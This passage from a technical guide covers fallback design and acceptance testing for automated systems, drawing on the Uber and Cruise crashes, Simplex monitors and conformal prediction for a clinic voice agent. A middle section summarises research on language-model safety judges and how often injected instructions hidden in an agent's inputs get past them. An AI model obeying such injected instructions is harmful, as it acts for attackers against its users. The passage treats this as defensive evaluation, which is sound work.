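On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs how the software classified her:

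| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
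| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software did not use the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path. She therefore appeared stationary again after each change, although the system's own detections showed her crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

The software could have avoided the crash without classifying the pedestrian correctly. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at 44.6 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres if the software had started braking at that point.

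The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called *action suppression*, because it was worried about violent braking after false alarms. During the pause, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. In effect, Uber had combined holding with a handover, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

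The car travelled roughly 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the pause. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and in such cases the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard after a delay of 0.3 seconds instead of the full pause, it would have hit her at about 19 mph.

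The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. The operator looked away from the road for 5 of the last 6 seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television programme. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

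After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and left Volvo's braking on. It also put two people in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so false alarms could still have been a problem at the higher speed.

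### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

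The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and the collision software wrongly registered a side impact. The car responded by pulling over, whereas after a frontal impact it would have stayed where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't classify this as a place to stop.

Much better evidence was available. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already moving. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a different fallback. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

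The fallback was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. The car had already stopped, and the fallback started it moving again.

A rough calculation shows how certain the car must be before making such a move. Suppose that blocking the lane until someone responds does 1 unit of harm, and that moving with a person trapped underneath does 1,000. The car should then move only if the probability of a trapped person is below about 0.1%. It could hardly be that sure just after hitting something it couldn't identify and losing track of a pedestrian. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. Koopman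 suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have pushed Cruise towards moving quickly.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. With the update, the car would have stayed still, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Cruise estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean from about one such collision every two years to about five a year.

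### Hazards without a fault

The Lion Air sensor was faulty, but in Tempe the driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and the investigation for Cruise found no hardware or software failure. In both cases the components worked as designed, but the design couldn't handle the situation, a weakness Koopman calls a *functional insufficiency*.

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", is a separate standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms and from foreseeable misuse, while ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic malfunctions. ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for unknown hazardous situations, then change the system or restrict its use to reduce the risk.

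Besides error codes, a fallback needs triggers based on signs of misperception, such as sensors that disagree, a person who disappears from tracking, or a label that keeps changing. A program that entered its fallback only after an error code would have carried on normally in Tempe, even though the label had changed at least three times by 2.7 seconds before the crash. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing could have started braking in time, though it would also have slowed the car for some harmless objects. In a voice agent, a tablet count that changes each time the caller repeats it should also trigger the fallback.

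### The Simplex pattern

Engineers can rarely verify a complex controller fully. The *Simplex* architecture lets them use one anyway by pairing it with a simple controller that they have verified. The complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether the simple one could still keep it safe. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer do so.

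The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the robot still has room to stop. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 4 m/s under a neural network and the simple controller only brakes. The monitor can leave the network in charge until the clear distance ahead falls to the 4 metres needed for braking plus the distance the robot covers during the switch. After that, even a perfect braking controller can't prevent a collision.

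Ordinary Simplex assumes that the monitor knows where the obstacles are. If the detector misses a worker and the monitor relies on the same detector, the switch never happens. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give the monitor its own way to find obstacles:

1. The main driving software detects objects with neural networks and plans the drive.
2. A geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering separates lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles.
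3. A comparison looks for obstacles that the lidar algorithm found and the main software missed.
4. If a missed obstacle could collide with the car before the car can stop, the safety layer brakes.

Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid a collision if it knows which space is occupied, even without knowing what occupies it. The lidar algorithm doesn't classify anything, so it avoids the kind of relabelling that delayed braking in Tempe.

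Because the algorithm is simple, they could work out how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it at each distance. That gives a speed limit. If the car brakes at $a$, reacts after a delay $L$ and can count on detecting an obstacle at distance $D$, it can stop in time at any speed up to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

With no delay, this is the earlier braking limit, $\sqrt{2aD}$. The simulated car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds. Its speed limit for an obstacle 0.75 metres tall is 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph. This implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range is 100 metres. A one-second pause like Uber's would lower the speed limit to 11.8 m/s.

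### What Perception Simplex can guarantee

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data:

| Obstacles in the data | Number |
|---|---|
| All labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those too close for the lidar | 93,030 |
| Of these, at risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Counted as detected by the automatic test | 7,402 |
| Possible misses | 163 |
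| Misses left after inspection by hand | 0 |

The paper attributes 153 of the possible misses to inaccurate labels in the data. In the other 10, the algorithm split one vehicle into two boxes in consecutive frames.

The 7,565 cases aren't independent, since the same vehicle can appear in many frames. If they were, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, but the actual evidence is weaker. The people who dismissed the 163 possible misses had also designed the system, so a second reviewer with no stake in it would make the result more convincing. Zero misses also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, because an algorithm that braked far too often could achieve the same result.

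The mathematical guarantee covers stationary obstacles of at least the chosen height, as long as the car stays under the speed limit and the lidar's operating conditions hold. It does not cover a pedestrian walking into the lane, though the system may still brake for one. It also excludes obstacles closer than the point where the lowest laser beam meets the ground. The pedestrian trapped under the Cruise car was in that kind of blind spot, and detecting her would have required other sensors. If the main software uses the same lidar, a blocked sensor can cause both layers to miss an obstacle, just as one bad phone line can make two checks fail.

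The clinic could use the same pattern with a keypad menu as the simple controller. Its programmers can test every path through a short menu, which they can't do for a conversation with a language model. The monitor would switch to the menu when the recogniser's readings remain in doubt.

### Switching without flicker

A fallback with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the warehouse robot slows down whenever its detector's confidence falls below 0.70. If the confidence hovers around that value, the robot will keep braking and accelerating, which wears out the machine and makes its movements hard for workers to predict.

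The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. Here the robot enters the fallback below 0.70 and leaves it only after three readings in a row above 0.85:

| Detector confidence | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.69 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 0.71 | Normal | Fallback |
| 0.68 | Fallback | Fallback |
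| 0.73 | Normal | Fallback |
| 0.86 | Normal | Fallback |
| 0.88 | Normal | Fallback |
| 0.90 | Normal | Normal |

The robot changes state twice instead of four times. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the normal variation in confidence when the scene is unchanged, which the team can measure from recordings. Too large a gap would keep the robot slow long after the problem has passed.

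The costs behind the clinic's 2% transfer threshold (100 for a missed emergency and 2 for a needless transfer) can also set the threshold for cancelling a transfer. Suppose that cancelling after the transfer has begun adds a cost of 1, because it confuses the caller. With a hazard probability of $p$, cancelling is worthwhile only if

$$100p + 1 < 2(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ must fall below about 1%. A caller whose probability moves between 1.5% and 2.5% will then stay in the queue for a nurse.

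Requiring several readings in a row is reasonable for leaving a fallback but risky for entering one. Uber's one-second pause delayed entry in this way, while the car was travelling nearly 20 metres per second. If single readings are too noisy to justify hard braking, the robot can slow gently on the first reading and brake harder if the next confirms it.

After some events, no sensor reading should be enough to end the fallback. A car that has hit something, or a robot that has lost track of a person beside it, can stay stopped until someone has looked at the scene and released it. Engineers call this *latching*. Latching wastes time whenever the alarm was false, so the team needs enough staff to respond quickly, or it will come under pressure to let the machine restart by itself.

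## Deciding that a check is good enough, and watching it afterwards

Before a check handles real calls, the team needs written limits on how often the whole chain, from the caller's voice to the action, may fail. The team should set these limits before the test, because once it has seen the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that those results meet.

Setting the limits starts with a list of hazards. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk about Dora, a phone agent that questions patients after surgery and counts as a medical device. The speaker begins with specific harms, such as the agent failing to recognise sudden vision loss or severe pain. The clinic's list might include an overdose, an allergic reaction and a person who won't wake up, each with its own miss rate.

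In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (October 2026), Hussein proposes "non-compensatory safety gates", limits that a good score elsewhere can't offset. Developers specify the intended use in advance, and clinicians judge which failures are critical. In a hypothetical case, an agent follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery, and a missed warning sign could block the agent's release even if its average score is good. Hussein sets no universal numbers for these limits and describes the framework as an untested conceptual proposal.

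The reason for such limits is easy to see in numbers. Suppose the clinic's system misses 2% of overdoses among nine-tenths of its callers and 12% among the other tenth, who share an accent that the recogniser handles badly. The overall miss rate is 3%. A single limit of 4% would pass this system, and a limit of 4% for each group would stop it. The clinic's full list might look like this:

| Failure | Applies to | Limit |
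|---|---|---|
| Overdose not transferred | Each main accent group | 2% |
| Overdose not transferred | Each type of line, including speakerphones | 2% |
| Overdose transferred with the wrong count | All callers | 5% |
| Harmless call transferred | Each main accent group | 5% |

If one miss in the test blocks release, the team must also set the number of test calls. A system that misses 1% of overdoses has a 61% chance of getting through 50 test calls without a miss, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300.

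### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

CATWAY's record of no unsafe instructions executed in 142 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

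Each of these trials has to be an instance of the hazard, here a call that reports an overdose. If one call in a hundred does, the clinic would have to record about 30,000 ordinary calls to collect 300 overdoses, and it needs a separate 300 for each group that has its own 1% limit. Actors can supply more overdose calls, but a bound based on those calls applies only to calls by actors.

A clean test is also hard to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, twice as good as a 1% limit requires, would get through 300 overdoses without a miss only 22% of the time. A team can allow a few misses in return for a larger test:

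| Misses allowed | Overdose calls needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The larger test matters most when there are many groups. With ten groups, a very good system that misses 0.1% of overdoses has only a 5% chance of passing if each group is tested on 300 calls and no misses are allowed. If each group is tested on 775 calls and up to three misses are allowed per group, the chance rises to 92%. Few clinics could collect the 7,750 overdose recordings this requires. A clinic with 60 recordings per group can at best show that the miss rate is below 5%, and should probably start with a narrower service.

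The team has to choose the row in advance. If it starts with 300 calls, sees a miss and keeps adding calls until the bound looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Recordings that developers have used to fix a fault also can't serve as fresh evidence.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent trials. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), 11 voice agents each handled the same 100 simulated calls to a bank three times. The error bars cover only the variation between those runs. As the researchers note, the error bars exclude uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, later changes to the agents, and the grader. If no scenario includes a certain kind of caller, 300 calls built on those 100 scenarios may reveal little more about that kind of caller than 100 calls would.

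A miss limit on its own is easy to meet, because a check that blocks everything never misses. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 23 language models as safety judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 *injected instructions*, which are commands that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. Half of the 35 were available to set each threshold, which was too few to support a 5% miss limit, so the calibration set all 23 models to block everything. With a 10% limit, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the injected instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

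### A threshold does not travel

Ray also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 with its built-in verdicts. One test set held 60 tool calls that Ray had selected and labelled, and the other was the set of 132 requests and injected instructions:

| Test set | Violations missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tool calls | 15% | 9% |
| Requests and injected instructions | 46% | 10% |

The miss rate tripled while the false-alarm rate barely changed. A team that moved this guard to a new task and tracked only complaints about blocked requests would not notice the increase in misses.

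Both sets are small. With 35 injected instructions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 62%, and the 15% is uncertain too. Some of the injected instructions also look harmless without the surrounding conversation, which the guard did not receive. Ray's explanation is that Meta built the guard to recognise harmful content, which a command such as an unauthorised payment needn't contain. Hu's figure of 34.5% for the same guard came from a third kind of material. A vendor's miss rate is therefore a reason to test a guard, but the clinic has to base its acceptance decision on a miss rate measured on its own hazards.

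The test should run with the check switched on, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with injected instructions, once with a check and once without. The attack succeeded only without the check on 34 tasks and only with it on 5, where blocking one action had led the agent to act differently afterwards. Scoring recorded actions would not reveal those five.

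### When a component upstream changes

A check can get worse without any change to its code. Suppose an update to the clinic's recogniser makes its probabilities more extreme but leaves every transcript, and therefore the word error rate, unchanged. For the caller who may have taken six, sixteen or sixty tablets, the probabilities change from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. With the clinic's earlier cut-off of 0.14, the conformal set shrinks from "six or sixteen" to "six", so the check passes the call.

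An update can also help most callers while harming some. Metzger and colleagues found that error rates for a minority accent rose sharply between generations of recognisers, and in τ-Voice, accents reduced performance more than noise did. Retesting only the average across callers would miss this, so each group should be checked against its acceptance limits again after every update.

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) measure in several ways how much a fixed component's performance depends on the system around it. In September 2026 they ran 14 voice agents on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line, three times each. Six of the agents used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same instructions and tools, but completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of their calls.

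The identity check is closer to the clinic's rule. Every agent used the same program to compare the caller's name with the name on the account. The program accepts names that sound alike, so it can tolerate some of a recogniser's spelling mistakes, but the first letter must match, so it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila". Depending on the agent, 22% to 46% of successful calls relied on this leniency. If a company switched to a recogniser that spells names differently, the same check could start rejecting legitimate customers.

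Background sound mattered even more:

| Background | Calls completed, all agents |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Agents answered the television, treated it as the caller, or cancelled their own replies. Some of these failures happened because the researchers had left noise reduction off for some agents. A team that tested only with street noise would have concluded that its agent coped well with noise. A new headset, a speakerphone or a waiting room with a screen can create conditions that the acceptance test never included.

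The clinic should therefore treat a version change in any upstream component as a change to the check. It can keep a library of recordings with known counts, including overdoses from every group, and rerun them all before accepting an update. Comparing the old and new results call by call is more informative than comparing averages, because an update that fixes ten calls and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged. The comparison has to include confidences as well as transcripts.

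Vendors of hosted recognisers may change a model without announcing it. To catch this, the clinic can send the same 50 recordings through the system every night. If the probabilities move more than they normally do from night to night, something upstream has probably changed, and the clinic should run the full library again.

### Errors in the test itself

A simulated caller and an automatic grader are also components that can fail. Of their 4,200 calls, Meyer and colleagues excluded 402:

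| Reason | Calls excluded |
|---|---|
| The simulated caller left its script | 305 |
| The grader reached a wrong verdict | 60 |
| The platform lost the session | 37 |

The callers skipped requests, supplied figures they should have asked for, or hung up while the agent was working. These mistakes can make a call harder or easier, so the researchers removed passes as well as failures. Only 36 of the 402 removed calls had passed, so removing them raised overall completion from 27.2% to 29.1%.

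They mattered much more for Vapi's agent, which filled the silence with stock phrases while its tools ran. The simulated caller often responded by hanging up, and removing 85 such calls helped raise the agent's score from 14.7% to 20.5%. Removing them is fair when comparing agents, because the caller had been instructed to wait. A clinic should be slower to exclude such calls, because real callers also hang up, leave things out and answer questions nobody asked. An overdose that goes unnoticed because the caller went off script still counts as a miss.

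Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a system handles all 300 test overdoses correctly, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of them as misses. The test will report about three misses, with only a 5% chance of reporting none. Staff can correct this by listening to every reported miss. They will find the opposite error, a real miss marked as a pass, only if they also review some of the passes.

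Meyer and colleagues checked 72 calls, half of them passes and half failures, and found no wrong verdicts. By the 3/n rule, that result would still allow an error rate of up to about 4%. They then searched 116 calls that looked suspicious and found 43 wrongful failures and one wrongful pass. The imbalance is encouraging for a safety test, but these calls were selected as likely errors, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

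A team should set its exclusion rules before it knows which calls failed, and publish the results with and without the exclusions.

### What to log

After release, the clinic's evidence comes from its log. For the caller with a hazard probability of 0.21, a useful entry would contain the following:

| Record | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with probabilities | Six 0.80, sixteen 0.15, sixty 0.05 | To check whether the true count was on the list |
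| Version of every component | Recogniser, classifier, check | To link a rise in errors to an update |
| Intent label, and whether the check ran | "Question about a medicine", yes | To find calls that skipped the check |
| Hazard probability and threshold | 0.21 and 0.02 | To replay the decision with other costs |
| Verdict and what followed | Transfer; a nurse answered after 40 seconds | To separate the decision from its execution |
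| Outcome | The nurse's count: sixteen | To measure misses and calibration |

The recording should stay available too, under whatever limits apply to medical data.

Each log entry should record both what the agent said and what it did. The grader in VAmoS Bench works from a single record of the conversation, the tool calls and their results, so it can catch an agent that tells a customer "your card is frozen" without calling any tool, or one that makes the right change after disclosing private details.

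The outcome column is the hardest to fill. Duke-Margolis (2026) quotes a common definition of a patient safety event that includes omissions and anything with the potential to cause harm. Under that definition, if a caller took sixteen tablets, heard standard advice and recovered, the case still counts as a miss.

Callers won't report most misses, because they usually can't tell that one has happened. If the system mishears "sixteen tablets" as "six", for example, the caller still hears a calm, plausible answer. In VAmoS Part Deux, the simulated caller said it was satisfied on 2,072 calls, 54.2% of which had failed. It had heard assurances such as "your payment is recorded" and couldn't check the account.

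### Sampling the calls that passed

Nurses see every call that the check transfers, so they find false alarms without a separate review. To find misses, staff have to listen to calls that passed. Suppose 10,000 calls pass in a month and 20 of them are missed overdoses. A random sample of 500 of those calls would contain one missed overdose on average, and none 36% of the time.

Staff will find more misses if they concentrate on doubtful calls, such as those where any reading was above 8. Suppose 1,000 of the passed calls are doubtful and contain 12 of the 20 misses. If staff reviewed 400 of these calls, they would find about five misses. Since they reviewed two-fifths of the doubtful calls, each miss found counts as 2.5, which gives an estimate of about 12 misses among the doubtful calls.

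The remaining 100 reviews should go to a random sample of the other 9,000 calls. These reviews will probably find no errors, but without them the clinic would have no evidence about errors made with high confidence. Even if all 100 are clean, the miss rate could still be 3%, or 270 missed overdoses among the 9,000 calls. Because this bound is so loose, the clinic has good reason to review a larger random sample, especially in the first months.

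### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets a threshold once and relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every case instead. If $\alpha$ is the share of cases in which the set may omit the truth, the method keeps a working allowance $\alpha_t$ and updates it as soon as the truth is known:

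$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest set omitted the truth and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower allowance means larger sets. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, seven of the clinic's calls might go like this:

| Call | Allowance used | True count in the set? | Next allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Yes | 0.105 |
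| 2 | 0.105 | Yes | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | No | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | Yes | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.070 | No | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | No | −0.020 |
| 7 | −0.020 | Yes | −0.015 |

The allowance moves nine times as far when a set omits the truth as when it includes it, so the moves balance when one set in ten omits the truth. On call 7 the allowance is negative, so the set contains every possible count. That set can't omit the truth, but the clinic would have to transfer the caller.

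Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error approaches the target however the data change. With the step of 0.005 used in their experiments and a starting allowance of 0.10, the average over $T$ cases is within $181/T$ of the target. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak at first. A larger step tightens the guarantee but makes the sets fluctuate more.

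In a test on daily stock prices, the method predicted how much a price would move. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a fixed threshold failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive threshold kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows.

### Why it needs prompt feedback

The clinic learns the true tablet count only when a nurse asks or someone listens to the recording, whereas a stock's price is public the next day. If the clinic's program counts every call without a complaint as a success, the allowance rises by 0.0005 per call and doubles to 20% after 200 calls, so the sets shrink while misses go unreported.

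Late answers are less harmful than missing ones, but they slow the response. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends the guarantee to answers that arrive up to $D$ rounds late, though some of the guarantee's constants grow by a factor of $D$. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a program that receives the true answer only when it requests one, much like a clinic that reviews a sample. To handle delays, the paper splits the cases into interleaved streams and runs a separate copy of the method on each.

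*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that a related monitoring guarantee still holds when answers arrive late, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. The clinic probably wouldn't meet that condition, because the true count may take longest to establish for callers who end up in hospital.

Robots have an advantage here because they observe the result of each move almost at once. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the same update inside a safety filter. A learned model scores how safe the planned action is, then scores the situation again after the robot has moved. If the first score is too optimistic too often, the filter becomes stricter and eventually hands control to a backup policy. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the model's first score is wrong when judged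 against its second, so an obstacle that the model never registers would not count as an error. There is also no certification that the backup policy is safe.

### How a good average can contain a bad hour

Suppose the clinic's sets omit the true count on exactly 100 of 1,000 calls, as intended. Forty of the 1,000 calls came during one night hour when a fault made the line noisy, and 24 of those 40 sets were wrong. The other 960 calls had 76 errors, or about 8%. The overall error rate met the target even though most of the sets were wrong during that hour.

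The update would have been too slow to help. With a step of 0.005, those 24 errors and 16 successes lower the allowance from 0.10 to zero, so the sets reach full size only as the hour ends. Even this timing assumes the clinic learns each true count immediately.

Controlling average coverage more tightly doesn't solve this. Even with perfectly calibrated sets, chance alone makes the average over 10,000 cases stray from its target by about 0.3 percentage points. To hold it closer than that, a method must sometimes issue sets that are too large or too small for the case at hand. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that no method can avoid this once the permitted deviation over $T$ cases shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Coverage at a given moment then varies more, even when the data are stable.

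*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version that keeps coverage close to the target over any short stretch of time. It would shorten the bad hour, but it needs the same feedback, and a good average within an hour can still hide poor coverage for one group of callers. The clinic's hazards are also rare, which limits how often the method can update. If it updates only on overdoses, and those are 1% of calls, it updates ten times in every thousand calls.

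For the clinic, a fixed threshold with frequent retesting is probably the better choice, along with alarms that don't depend on knowing the true count. Useful signals include the share of calls with no number in the transcript, the average confidence in the count, the share of calls that skip the check, and the transfer rate. Suppose the clinic takes 60 calls an hour and normally transfers 5% of them. Even if the check is working, an hour has a 4.6% chance of passing with no transfers, so an alarm triggered by one such hour would sound about once a day. The chance of three in a row is about 1 in 10,000, so after three the system should switch to its keypad menu while someone listens to the calls.
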